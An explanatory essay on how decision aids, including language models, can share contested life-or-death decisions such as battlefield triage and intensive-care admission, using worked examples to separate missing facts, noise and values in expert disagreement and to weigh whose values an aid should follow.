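# Sharing life-or-death decisions between people and AI when experts disagree on the right answer

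## Decisions on which competent experts disagree

A contested decision is one on which competent, informed experts choose differently and no accepted test shows one of them right. Medicine has many, such as whether to operate on a frail patient, who gets the last intensive-care bed, and whom to treat first after a bombing. Judges and child-protection workers face others. In several of these fields, people now use decision aids, meaning any software that predicts, recommends or decides in a case. The operator is the person who works with the aid on the case, such as a medic, a doctor or a screening worker. Developers usually test such software against an answer key, a list of answers that count as correct, but a contested decision has no answer key that all the experts would accept.

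In 2022 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, called for proposals to build software that could make decisions on which experts disagree, without a human in the loop. Under the call, *In the Moment (ITM)*, the software would be judged by how closely it matches trusted people in the attributes that shape their choices. DARPA chose triage, the sorting of casualties by priority when there is too little help for all of them, because it is a real problem for both soldiers and civilians and because it gets at "core issues around trust and delegating decision-making", as programme manager Matt Turek put it in DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023). The work has since spread from medicine to cybersecurity, according to *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), by the contractor Kitware.

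### Diagnosis and treatment

Doctors can usually check a diagnosis later against a biopsy, an operation or the course of the illness. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, on 143 published diagnostic puzzles. Two physicians scored each of its lists of suspected diseases from zero to five by how close the list came to the known diagnosis, and the correct diagnosis appeared in 78.3% of cases. Some diagnoses are harder to check. Prospect's *Signal failure* recounts how two psychiatrists independently assessed 426 hospital patients and agreed on the illness only half the time, with no biopsy to show which of them was right.

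Deciding what to do about an illness is different from diagnosing it. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a two-centimetre nodule found by chance in the upper lung of a hospital patient. Everyone may agree that it is quite likely to be cancer, but the best next step depends on the circumstances. An immediate biopsy suits a patient who is unlikely to come back, while a scheduled one suits a health system that reliably follows up. A patient who dreads invasive procedures might have a scan first, and repeated imaging may be enough for someone with little time left to live.

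Goh and colleagues scored 92 physicians on five cases of this kind. Because the cases had no single correct answer, five people convened for each case wrote a rubric that gave points for every answer they found reasonable, so a score of 40% is neither a pass nor a fail. When Brodeur and colleagues gave the same five cases to o1-preview, it earned a median of 86% of the points, against 34% for physicians with conventional resources. The model evidently named far more of what the panels thought worth naming, but the rubric cannot measure whether it would choose better between two plans that both earn credit. Goh and colleagues also warn that longer answers may earn points through length alone.

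Another reason later facts help less with treatment is that they show only what followed the option the doctor took. Nobody observes what would have followed the other. Records of many similar patients can partly fill that gap, but even very good records may leave the choice open. Andrew Parsons, a physician at the University of Virginia whose article NDTV republished in 2026, describes two 68-year-old men with the same slow-growing prostate cancer. A study of more than 82,000 men over 15 years found that fewer than 3 in 100 died of the disease whether they had treatment or monitoring, though the cancer spread about twice as often in those who chose monitoring. Parsons thinks both of his patients are right, although they choose differently. One cannot bear to live with an untreated tumour and chooses treatment. The other has advanced heart failure, has watched a friend come out of radiation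 diminished, and chooses to wait.

In that example, the patient's own preferences settle the matter. In triage, someone else has to weigh the patients' interests against each other, because one casualty's preferences cannot decide what another should give up, and the casualties may be unable to express any. Most of the 26 German military and civilian physicians interviewed for *Ethical aspects of triage in civil and military contexts* (Seelig, Orzechowski and Steger, 2026) thought it very unlikely or impossible that a medic could obtain informed consent in triage at the scene.

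### An example with two casualties

In an example with invented numbers, a medic reaches two casualties and can treat only one of them first. Treatment raises casualty A's chance of survival from 10% to 50%, and casualty B's from 60% to 90%. If they survive, A will have a severe disability and B will recover fully.

Let w be the weight given to a life with A's disability relative to a life like B's, so at w = 0.5 A's life counts half as much as B's. Treating A first adds 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40 to A's chance of survival, which is worth 0.40w. Treating B first adds 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 to B's chance, which counts in full. A therefore comes first when 0.40w is greater than 0.30, that is, when w is above 0.75.

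Suppose the medic has overestimated how much treatment helps A, and the real gain is 0.35. The threshold is then 0.30 / 0.35, or about 0.86. The table combines each estimate with three values of w.

| w | Worth of treating A first, if A's gain is 0.40 | Worth of treating A first, if A's gain is 0.35 | Who comes first (treating B is worth 0.30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.21 | B on either estimate |
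| 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.28 | A on the first estimate, B on the second |
| 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.35 | A on either estimate |

Better survival data would thus change the mind of a medic whose w is 0.8, but not the minds of the other two. Outcome records can correct the percentages but cannot determine w. Facts about how people live with A's disability are relevant to w, but two medics could agree on all of them and still disagree about how much the disability should count when choosing whom to save, or whether it should count at all.

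That last doubt is serious. Seelig and colleagues recall that during the Covid-19 pandemic, disability groups objected that purely utilitarian triage could disadvantage disabled people. Any w below 1 is open to this objection. Members of the public have shown similar unease. In the 2020 British survey *Which factors should be included in triage?*, about 40% of respondents preferred to toss a coin between patients with different kinds or degrees of disability. This makes sense for a respondent who sets w at 1 and thinks the two patients have equal prospects. It may also express a refusal to compare lives in this way, in which case no value of w describes the respondent's view.

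Saying that only survival should count does not help much either. One of the German military physicians told Seelig and colleagues that a better chance of survival is the only factor in a properly done triage. In the example, this could mean the higher chance once treated, which favours B (90% against 50%), or the larger gain from treatment, which favours A (40 percentage points against 30). If the aim is the greatest number of survivors, as it was for the interviewed physicians as a group, A comes first, because treating A first gives an average of 1.1 survivors and treating B first gives 1.0.

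### Missing facts, noise and values

Suppose, then, that one medic treats A first and a colleague treats B. Their disagreement can have three sources.

Experts may disagree because they lack facts or have different ones. Two experts could both put w at 0.8, while one believes that A gains 0.40 and the other, who has seen such wounds go badly, believes that A gains 0.35. If they had reliable records of similar casualties, they would agree.

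The difference may also be noise, which is variation in judgement that reflects neither the facts of the case nor the judge's stable values. Given the same two casualties, a medic whose w hovers around 0.75 might pick A in the morning and B at the end of a long shift. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Noise*, give the example of a doctor whose decisions depend on the time of day, but they also use the word when two doctors diagnose identical patients differently. The reviewer in Prospect asks why variation in judgement should count as noise, and what the signal is. For a diagnosis, the signal is the disease the patient has. It is much harder to say what the signal is for w. A medic who always counts a disabled life in full and a colleague who never does are both consistent, and calling the gap between them noise would assume that one correct w exists and that both are trying to find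 it.

Experts may also disagree because they hold different values. If one medic sets w at 1 and the other at 0.6, they still disagree after sharing every record and taking time to reconsider. DARPA draws part of this distinction in its call for proposals, which lists uncertainty about an action's outcome separately from uncertainty about how to value foreseeable outcomes.

The distinction matters in practice because addressing one source of disagreement does not reduce the others. Better records supply missing facts, and a fixed rule or an average of several judgements reduces noise, but none of these determines what w should be.

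Most real disagreements probably have several causes, because survival estimates are nearly always uncertain, people waver, and someone has to put a value on the outcomes. The choice alone reveals little about the causes. A medic might say "B first" because they doubt the treatment, are tired, or value A's life less.

Even a careful study can fail to separate the sources of disagreement. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) asked 25 physicians to choose between two medically reasonable options in each of 50 written dilemmas. In 24 of the dilemmas, no more than 70% of the panel chose the same option. Overall agreement was 0.244 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is unanimity. Each dilemma involved a conflict among some of four values: the patient's autonomy, the patient's good, the avoidance of harm, and justice.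 Eleven of the physicians made choices that suggested they weighted these values unequally, in a pattern chance would not easily explain, so part of the disagreement probably comes from values. For the other 14, the study could not distinguish their weights from equal ones. Each physician also answered each case only once, so a study with repeated cases would be needed to find out how many would give the same answer a week later.

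The researchers built the dilemmas to be hard, and reviewing physicians rejected 60 of 110 candidates, so the figures don't measure how common contested decisions are in ordinary practice. They do show that physicians can also disagree about which values are at stake. When eight physicians labelled which values each option promoted or violated, any two gave the same label only 59% of the time. Most disagreements arose because one saw a value at stake where the other saw none.

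Chandak and colleagues also put every dilemma to 12 language models, ten times each. The typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the cases, including many on which the physicians split. Such a model has little noise across repeats of a question, but its answers may still be wrong. An aid that always sets w to 0.6 is as consistent as one that always sets it to 1, yet the two will send the medic to different casualties whenever the choice depends on w.

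### Answers that are still wrong

A decision with no single right answer can still have wrong ones. Suppose the example also includes a casualty C, who has a broken finger and will survive whether or not the medic stops to help. Treating C first is wrong for every value of w, because it improves nobody's chance of survival. A medic can also be wrong by her own standards. If she sets w at 0.6, accepts the percentages and the sum, and still treats A first, she has made a mistake, even though a colleague with different values could defend the same act.

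The panels that Goh and colleagues convened followed this principle, so only answers within the reasonable range earned points. DARPA took a similar idea from medical imaging. Radiologists often disagree about exactly where a tumour or an organ ends, so researchers compare an algorithm's outline with the whole spread of experts' outlines. According to DARPA's launch statement, *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022), the algorithm counts as comparable to a human if its outline falls within that spread over many trials.

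This is a sensible test, but experts can share a mistake. If every medic in the reference group overestimated how much treatment helps casualties like A, an aid that made the same error would still fall inside the range. The spread of expert opinion is a fair guide to which values are defensible, but it is a poor substitute for outcome records when they exist.

### Trust, reliance and delegation

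Suppose the medic has an aid that estimates the survival chances given above and uses w = 0.7. It recommends treating B first, since 0.40 × 0.7 = 0.28 is less than 0.30. The medic would set w at 0.9, which makes treating A worth 0.36.

Trust is an attitude, the belief that the aid will help one achieve one's goals under uncertainty. The medic trusts the aid if she believes it will help her do her job, even though she cannot check its percentages at the roadside. Reliance is behaviour, and she relies on the aid if she treats B because the aid put B first. People can have either without the other. A medic who does not trust the aid may follow it because she has no time to think, and one who trusts it may still go to A because he is lying nearer.

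With forty casualties, the medic might go further and delegate, letting the aid set the whole order and treating whoever comes next. The aid's w of 0.7 then applies to all forty, including those where she would have chosen differently.

Calibrated reliance means relying on the aid when, and as much as, its merits warrant. If past records show that about half of the casualties to whom the aid gave a 50% chance survived, and that its other estimates hold up equally well, the medic has good reason to use its percentages. She has much less reason to accept its ranking, because the ranking contains a value she does not share. (That would change if her service had set w at 0.7 with proper authority.) So she might use the aid's percentages and treat A. She would be relying on the aid too much if she followed its ranking merely because its percentages are good, and too little if she ignored good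 percentages because she dislikes the ranking.

Turek (2024), in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, defines trust differently, as a human's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithmic system. This ties trust closely to one act, which suits a programme meant to find out whether soldiers would hand triage over to software. But someone willing to delegate may still not do it. A medic who says in an interview that she would let the aid decide the order of treatment may take that decision back when it sends her past casualty A.

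## Finding out why the experts disagree

Anyone planning to build an aid for a contested decision should first find out why the experts disagree, because the remedy depends on the cause. An audit to find this out has four steps. First, several experts judge the same written cases, each working alone so that they don't influence each other. Some weeks later, they judge a sample of those cases again. The auditors then supply the facts that were missing and ask for new judgements. Finally, the experts answer probes, which are short test cases with fixed options and only one value at stake.

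### One round of judgements

The first step alone can show how far experts differ. In late 2025, Chacko, Kanna and colleagues asked 83 intensive-care staff in the English West Midlands, including 47 senior doctors who make admission decisions, how likely they would be to admit each of ten patients (*The ICUPASS Study*, 2026). A separate panel of eight consultants had already sorted the patients into four clear admissions, three clear refusals and three who could reasonably go either way. On a ten-point scale, the middle half of the senior doctors' ratings spanned 4 points for both the ambiguous patients and the supposedly clear admissions. The patient who divided the senior doctors most, with a span of 6 points, was one of the panel's clear admissions.

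Chacko and colleagues infer that many such cases have no single decision that everyone would accept as correct. Their evidence is a 6-point span across all the ratings, but those ratings cover ten very different patients, so part of the span exists only because some patients were better candidates for intensive care than others. The spans for individual patients are better evidence of disagreement, but they don't show its cause, because each doctor rated each patient only once.

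The reasons staff chose for refusing admission help a little in explaining why they disagreed. The most common reason, in 269 of 830 responses, was futility, meaning that intensive care would not change the outcome. This is a forecast that could be checked against records of similar patients. In another 120 responses, the reason was high mortality within six months, which combines a forecast with a judgement about how high is too high.

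More respondents would not have solved the problem. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that one-off, anonymous choices between two options reveal only the share of people who chose each one. If medics split evenly between treating casualty A first and treating casualty B first, every medic might be choosing at random, or half might always choose A and half always B. It may also be that no medic has a preference and each picks one only because the form requires it. All three would produce the same even split, and no statistical test of those answers can tell them apart.

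Researchers can ask the same people again to see how much of the split is stable, and offer "either" as an answer to see how many have no preference. The British respondents who preferred to toss a coin between patients would have looked divided if the form had made them choose. Saravanan and colleagues tested their results only on artificial data made to fit their proofs, so they do not know how real experts would divide.

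### The same experts, weeks later

Suppose two medics judge 100 pairs of casualties and disagree on 30. When they repeat the exercise weeks later, each contradicts his own earlier choice on 18. (These numbers are invented.) We can't subtract 18 from 30 to conclude that the medics really disagree on 12 cases, because noise hides disagreement as well as creating it. Two medics with opposite views will agree whenever one of them mistakenly chooses against his own view.

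Assume that each medic has a stable choice in every case and departs from it 10% of the time, at random. He contradicts himself when he departs on one occasion but not the other, which happens 2 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.18 of the time, as observed. Let d be the share of cases in which the two medics' stable choices differ. Where their stable choices match, they disagree 18% of the time, again because one departs and the other does not. Where their stable choices differ, they disagree the other 82% of the time. Therefore:

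0.30 = 0.18(1 − d) + 0.82d = 0.18 + 0.64d

This gives d = 0.12 / 0.64, or about 0.19, so the medics have a stable disagreement on about 19 of the 100 cases. About 15 of the 30 disagreements they recorded fall in those cases. The other 15 fall in cases where both would normally choose the same casualty, so a developer who treated all 30 as differences of principle would be wrong about half of them.

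The 18% is plausible, at least for members of the public. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues had 404 laypeople choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Every session included the same six pairs of patients twice, with the layout shuffled so that participants would not recognise them. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. If these departures were random, two answers by the same person would differ about 11% to 32% of the time. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues used a similar design in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), with fewer people but up to ten sessions. Doctors who allocate organs may be more consistent than either group.

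People wavered least when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and more when the features pulled in different directions. This matters for the calculation, which assumed that the medics waver equally on every case. If s is the rate at which a medic contradicts himself, the general formula is:

disagreement between medics = s + (1 − 2s)d

Suppose all the disagreements and reversals fall on 60 hard cases. The medics then disagree on half of those cases (30 of 60) and contradict themselves on 30% (18 of 60), so d = 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.5. Stable disagreement now covers 30 of the original 100 cases instead of 19. Auditors should therefore repeat enough easy and hard cases to do the calculation separately for each kind.

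If the second round comes too soon, experts will remember their answers and seem more consistent than they are, but if it comes much later, some will have changed their minds for good reasons. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired or working out what they cared about, and their choices alone weren't enough to tell which. Showing experts both of their answers and asking which one they stand by and why would help.

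If most of the disagreement is noise, a fixed protocol or an average can reduce it. Averaging four independent judgements halves random error. But a simple vote may not be the best way to combine experts. Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, had 11 consultants at a Glasgow hospital grade how ill the same 60 intensive-care patients were, and trained a separate model on each consultant's grades. When they tested the models on other patients, majority votes consistently did worse than the best alternative, which was usually to first leave out consultants whose grades a model could not learn to reproduce.

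A consultant's grades may be hard to learn because they are erratic or because they follow a subtle rule, and nobody can tell which without a second round of grading. The models agreed only modestly with one another, at 0.255 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. That figure probably overstates how much the consultants disagreed, because each model learned imperfectly and from only 60 patients.

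### Level, pattern and occasion noise

When experts give scores instead of choosing between options, auditors can use the decomposition that Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein set out in *Noise*. They call the total variation between judges of the same case system noise, and divide it as follows:

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

pattern noise² = stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

The squares add up because each kind of noise is a standard deviation, a measure of typical distance from the average. Level noise is the variation in judges' overall averages. *How noisy is your company*, a review of the book in strategy+business, gives the example of judges who differ in how severely they sentence bank robbers. Pattern noise is the variation that remains after accounting for these averages, such as when one judge is unusually harsh on a particular kind of defendant. Part of it is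 stable, and the rest is occasion noise, such as when a radiologist reads the same mammogram differently on different days.

Suppose that two medics score casualties' priority from 0 to 100, and that these scores are typical of many similar pairs.

| | Casualty A | Casualty B | Medic's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medic 1 | 70 | 50 | 60 |
| Medic 2 | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| Casualty's average | 55 | 55 | 55 |

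Each medic's average is 5 points from the overall average, so level noise is 5. With that difference removed, medic 1 still scores A 10 points higher than expected and B 10 points lower, while medic 2 does the opposite, so pattern noise is 10. System noise is the square root of 25 + 100, or about 11. If repeated scoring shows that occasion noise is 6, the stable part of the pattern noise is the square root of 100 − 36, which is 8.

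Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein would count that 8 as noise. But medic 1 consistently puts A first and medic 2 consistently puts B first, as they would if medic 1 gave full weight to A's life with a disability and medic 2 did not. Different beliefs about the facts, or a habit that neither medic could defend, could also produce this pattern. The formula separates variation by where it occurs but doesn't identify the cause. Only occasion noise is safe to average away without investigating further.

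Level noise may also reflect experts' values. In intensive care, a doctor who rates every patient higher than his colleagues do will admit more of them, perhaps because he thinks even a slim chance of survival justifies a bed. In triage, level noise often does no harm, because a medic who adds ten points to every casualty's score leaves their order unchanged.

### The same cases with the facts filled in

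Some disagreements about facts look like differences of philosophy. *Understanding How Clinicians Personalize Fluid and Vasopressor Decisions in Early Sepsis Management* (Munroe, Weinstein and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 550 US clinicians on how they would treat low blood pressure caused by sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They could give more fluid, start vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), do both or do neither. When the patient had already received two litres of fluid, 60.8% would give more and 78.1% would start vasopressors.

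These percentages are averages over patients who differed in blood pressure and other signs. Two clinicians who saw the same patient would therefore disagree about fluid at most 48% of the time (2 × 0.608 × 0.392), and possibly much less. Also, only 4.9% of those invited answered even one case.

In the comments, 189 respondents asked for more information, most often the patient's weight or an ultrasound scan. In an audit, respondents would get both and answer again. But some of the relevant facts are still unknown. Trials of giving less fluid and starting vasopressors earlier found neither approach clearly better than the other. Both sides presumably want the patient to live, so setting an aid to one side's values would not resolve the disagreement. Munroe and colleagues want further trials that fit the treatment to the patient.

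Experts who are given a fact may not believe it. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, a review of earlier research, describes a study in which neurosurgeons estimated the chance of functional recovery within six months for patients with severe brain injuries. The middle half of the surgeons' estimates ran from 10% to 40% in the comparison group and from 10% to 50% among those who received evidence-based estimates.

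The surgeons' estimates of recovery were also linked to their recommendations. For every extra percentage point of expected recovery, the odds that a surgeon recommended treatment without surgery were about 3% lower. If that held over the whole range, the odds would be about 70% lower for a surgeon who expected a 50% chance of recovery than for one who expected 10%. Auditors should therefore ask experts for their own estimates after supplying the facts, because otherwise they may mistake experts' doubts about those facts for a difference in values.

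Suppose the two medics receive reliable survival figures and accept them. They now disagree on 24 of the 100 cases instead of 30, and still contradict themselves on 18. Under the earlier assumption of equal wavering, d falls to 0.06 / 0.64, or about 0.09. Missing facts accounted for roughly half of their stable disagreement, leaving about nine cases unexplained.

### Probes that vary only a value

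The medics may disagree on those nine cases because their values differ, but they may also be reasoning differently from the same figures. Probes can help separate these explanations. Each probe targets one decision-maker attribute, a measurable tendency in how someone trades one value against another.

A set of probes would keep the two casualties' chances of survival from the earlier example and change only A's expected disability, from none to severe. If a medic puts A first when A would recover fully, but B first when A would be severely disabled, the disability is lowering w, the weight the medic gives A's life, below 0.75. If the medic puts A first in every probe, w stays above 0.75.

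If a medic puts B first even in the version without any disability, A's disability cannot be the reason. She may not believe the figures, or she may favour whoever is more likely to survive once treated. Medics should see each probe more than once, because they can waver on these too. They should also be able to answer "either" or decline to compare the two lives.

If experts still disagree after reliable facts, repeated questions and probes, someone with authority has to choose the values explicitly. Averaging their values would only hide that choice. If one medic sets w at 0.6 and the other at 1, the average of 0.8 puts A first, although neither medic holds that value and nobody has decided that the service should use it.

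### When each case has only one judge

A full audit takes a lot of experts' time, and ordinary records usually contain only one expert's decision per case. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, developed a way to infer agreement from such records. They first train a model to predict the experts' decisions. If the model's probabilities are accurate, then in cases where it gives a decision at least a 95% chance, the experts made that decision about 95% of the time or more.

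That might still reflect one person's habits, for instance if the same worker takes all the night calls. So the researchers calculate how much each prediction would change if one expert's decisions counted slightly more, and exclude cases where the prediction depends on only a few people. The aid learns from the experts' decisions in the cases that remain and from recorded outcomes in all others.

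The method is meant for work in which outcomes capture only part of what experts care about. In child protection, a record of whether the authorities later removed a child from home misses children who were at risk but whose families needed help rather than removal. De-Arteaga and colleagues applied the method to 46,544 reports of suspected abuse or neglect. Their model was better than one trained on removals alone at identifying cases in which investigators confirmed the report or offered the family services, and about as good at predicting removals.

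They also simulated hospital triage, where they could define which patients truly needed priority. With the combined labels, a model ranked a random patient who needed priority above one who did not about 86% of the time, compared with 80% with outcomes alone. The figure for the combined labels fell to 60% when every simulated expert turned away all women. The method still worked when experts turned away 80% of the women who needed priority, because their decisions then varied too much to count as consistent. It is therefore most vulnerable to a prejudice that all the experts share and nearly always act on, and nobody can tell such a prejudice from expertise using only records of their decisions.

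The method can identify cases on which experts agree but not cases on which they disagree, since experts who agree may still be hard to predict if they know things the records leave out, such as what a caller said on the phone. Falling back on outcomes as the label makes sense if experts disagree because they lack facts, but if they disagree over w, outcomes cannot supply the label and the developer still needs the audit.

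### Mistaking noise for principle, and settled questions for contested ones

Chacko and colleagues suggest that a patient's access to intensive care may depend on the "individual philosophy and risk tolerance" of the doctor on call. But without repeated judgements from the same doctor, we can't tell whether it could depend just as much on the sort of day the doctor is having. Mistaking such noise for principle does real harm once a developer fits an aid to a particular person. When Keswani and colleagues trained models on individual participants' choices, one type of model made errors 16 percentage points more often for the least steady group than for the steadiest. If a developer builds a doctor's attribute profile (scores for how the doctor weighs different values) from choices the doctor made while tired one afternoon, the aid may keep repeating those choices as if they were the doctor's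 convictions.

The opposite mistake is to call a question contested just because experts answer it differently. *Heterogeneity in Responding to Clinical Vignettes Depicting Sepsis* reports that treatment varied considerably even though the guidelines were straightforward. Few clinicians took all the recommended steps, and the variation was not related to their professional background or psychological traits. An aid set to match clinicians who skip effective steps would preserve their omissions as if they reflected the clinicians' values, when a checklist or more training might correct them.

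Auditors should look at guidelines and trials before asking whose values to follow. They should also ask clinicians why they departed from the guidelines, since some departures may be justified, such as holding back fluid from a patient with a failing heart, while others are mistakes, such as forgetting a step.

Agreement among a small panel cannot settle whether a case is clear-cut. *Impact of nonclinical factors on intensive care unit admission decisions* classed a case as clear-cut if at least seven of eight physicians agreed (a threshold of more than 80%). This is a reasonable way to sort cases for a study, but the West Midlands panel also had eight members, and the senior doctors still disagreed about the cases it considered clear admissions.

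## Choosing whose values the aid should follow

If experts still disagree about values after an audit, the main options are for the aid to follow the values of the operator, a panel of trusted experts, the institution (through its protocol), the public or the patient. A developer can also choose none of them and have the aid show the range of defensible answers. In the running example, this choice determines who sets w, the weight given to a life with casualty A's disability. A comes before casualty B only when w is above 0.75.

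An aid will favour some values over others even if its developer doesn't choose them. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) reports that language models put equal distribution of resources ahead of benefit to the patient in dilemmas about rare diseases, although nobody had set them to. A language model wrote the test cases and no clinicians answered them, so the study can't show whether doctors would have the same priorities.

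### What the law rules out

Some values should not guide the aid, whoever holds them. Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention of 1949, which protects wounded and sick members of armed forces, accepts "only urgent medical reasons" for treating one casualty before another. It also forbids adverse distinctions based on nationality, among other grounds. These rules conflict with an attribute called affiliation focus, the tendency to put casualties from one's own side first. If a medic would treat a comrade's broken arm before an enemy soldier's severe bleeding, an aid that matched her perfectly would help her breach the Convention. Affiliation is hard to defend even as a tie-breaker between equally urgent casualties, at least where it amounts to nationality.

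Article 12 is less clear about w. A's likely disability is a medical fact, but it doesn't make B's treatment any more urgent.

Disability law is more specific. In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule under Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, which bans disability discrimination in federally funded programmes. The rule forbids providers funded by the department from denying or limiting treatment because they believe a disabled person's life has less value. A w of 0.6 comes close to expressing that belief as a number. Lawyers might dispute whether the rule covers A, because his disability would result from the new wound, and it applies more obviously to a hospital than to a medic in combat. But if A had been disabled before the attack and both casualties had reached an American emergency department, a w below 1 would be very hard to defend.

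Developers should therefore remove unlawful settings before they ask anyone about values. For example, they could fix w at 1 for any disability a patient already has, so that no operator or committee can lower it.

### What each choice asks of a model

In *Position*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) describe three ways a model can reflect people's differing values. They define these for language models but think the definitions apply to other systems too.

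An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. It is named after the Overton window, the range of ideas that a public finds acceptable at a given time. A steerably pluralistic model takes a value or perspective as input and gives an answer that follows from it. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

Suppose 60% of a service's medics would treat B first and 40% would treat A first. An Overton-pluralistic aid would present both options, with the reasons for each. A steerable aid would put A first when someone set w to 0.9 and B first when they set it to 0.6. A distributional aid would put B first in 60% of its runs and A first in the rest.

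An aid that follows the operator, a panel, a protocol, the patient or an agreed set of public weights has to be steerable. Showing the range of reasonable answers requires Overton pluralism. Distributional pluralism is useful for predicting how a group of medics would split, but an aid that worked this way would pick answers at random, in proportion to how many medics favour each. Two identical pairs of casualties could get opposite answers by chance, and Sorensen and colleagues accept that such randomness is undesirable where a model's behaviour needs tight control. Some people think a lottery is fair, including the British respondents who would toss a coin between patients, but a coin toss gives each patient an equal chance, whereas the aid would favour whichever patient most medics prefer.

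Steerability is also hard to achieve. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), researchers gave language models 20 examples of a person's choices between kidney patients and tested how well the models predicted that person's other choices. The examples produced little or no systematic improvement. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 examples predicted about 82% of choices correctly when respondents had to pick a patient, and 76% when they could also decline to decide. The examples therefore contained enough information about the person, but the language models used it poorly. A developer who simply prompts a language model to decide like a particular medic may get decisions based on the model's default values instead of the medic's.

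### The operator

In *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025) argue that the aid should follow the operator's values. Their research was part of In the Moment. An operator can check a tool that diagnoses equipment faults by seeing whether the machine then works, but a medic choosing between A and B has no such check and very little time. Cohn and colleagues argue that she will find an aid credible, and worth acting on, if it weighs outcomes as she does. She may also have to answer for the decision afterwards, which is easier if it reflects her own values.

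DARPA's account of the programme is not entirely clear about whom the aid should match. Turek writes about aligning it with "trusted humans", but also about an alignment score between the aid and the person meant to trust it. These may be different people. A young medic might willingly let an experienced surgeon decide the order of treatment, even if his w differs from hers, because she thinks he has considered the question more carefully. An aid set to his values might then suit her better than one set to her own.

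The main objection to matching the aid's values to the operator's is that a casualty's fate then depends on which medic is on duty. If the day-shift medic sets w at 0.9, her aid puts A first and A has a 50% chance of survival. If the night-shift medic sets it at 0.6, his aid puts B first and A's chance is 10%, although nothing about A is different except when he was wounded.

Defenders of matching can reply that medics without an aid also follow their own values. That is true, but a matched aid makes the differences between medics' decisions more systematic. It applies each medic's w consistently, whereas unaided medics sometimes waver and make the same choice despite having different values. The aid also makes these differences easy to remove. Once w is a software setting, the service could give every medic the same one, and if it doesn't, it has chosen to let decisions depend on which medic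 is on duty.

Cohn and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They warn that personalisation could amplify individual biases, as when an aid gives severely disabled patients lower priority because its user cares strongly about quality of life. They also note that results may depart from accepted standards if a system favours the reasoning of one or a few people. They propose keeping personalisation within limits set by military doctrine or ethical standards, so that the aid complements doctrine and never overrides it.

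The effect of this remedy depends on how tight the limits are. Suppose doctrine allowed any w from 0.8 to 1. The night-shift medic's aid would have to use 0.8 instead of 0.6, and both aids would put A first. But if new records lowered A's estimated gain from treatment to 0.35, the threshold would rise to about 0.86, and the two aids would give different answers again. Tighter limits would prevent more of these disagreements but leave less to personalise. Doctrine also can't set limits on questions it doesn't address, and these may include the cases that divide medics most.

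### Trusted experts and the institution's protocol

If a panel of trusted experts chose the values, every medic's aid would use the same ones, so they would no longer depend on who was on duty. Experienced clinicians have also seen how people live with serious injuries, which is relevant to w. But most of their training concerns facts. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, remark that medical training does not seem especially helpful for judging how much it should matter that a patient has small children. The same may be true of judging how much a disability should count.

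A panel also has to combine its members' values, and the method it uses can determine who is treated first. Suppose five experts set w at 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0. The three with the lowest values would treat B first, so B wins a majority vote. But the average is 0.78, which puts A first. Neither method is obviously right, so the panel should choose one before anyone knows which casualties would benefit.

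A protocol has an advantage over a panel's private views because an institution responsible for patients has adopted it and, if it is public, patients and their families can read it and object. But a protocol can contain value judgements that nobody has properly defended. According to Freedman and colleagues, many kidney exchanges give each possible transplant a weight, which committees often set in an opaque and ad hoc way. The US system they describe considered, among many other factors, which hospital had registered the patient and whether the patient had previously donated an organ. There may be good reasons for considering both, but a patient who loses out can't easily challenge a weight that nobody has explained.

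For triage, the protocol is probably still the best place to set w, because choosing between casualties is a decision about how a service treats people, and the service should answer for it. The protocol should state the value of w openly and explain it. A panel and the public could advise on the number.

### The public

Members of the public have a claim because any of them could one day be casualty A or casualty B, and they don't know which. Freedman and colleagues show how an algorithm could use the public's judgements. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors. Software looks for the set of swaps that produces the most transplants. Often several sets tie, and the researchers used public preferences to choose among them.

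They first asked 100 people, recruited online, to name four characteristics that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Age came up 80 times as something to consider and 10 times as something to ignore. For health-related behaviour, such as diet and drug use, the counts were 53 and 5, and for general health they were 44 and 9. Only 18 people thought of dependants, so the researchers left that characteristic out. The instructions had mentioned age as an example, which probably raised its count.

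Another 289 people then chose between pairs of invented patients. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk either one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. These traits made eight possible patients and 28 possible pairs, and every participant judged all 28. The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank won 94% of the comparisons. The healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank won 56%, and the 30-year-old heavy drinker with skin cancer in remission won about 44%.

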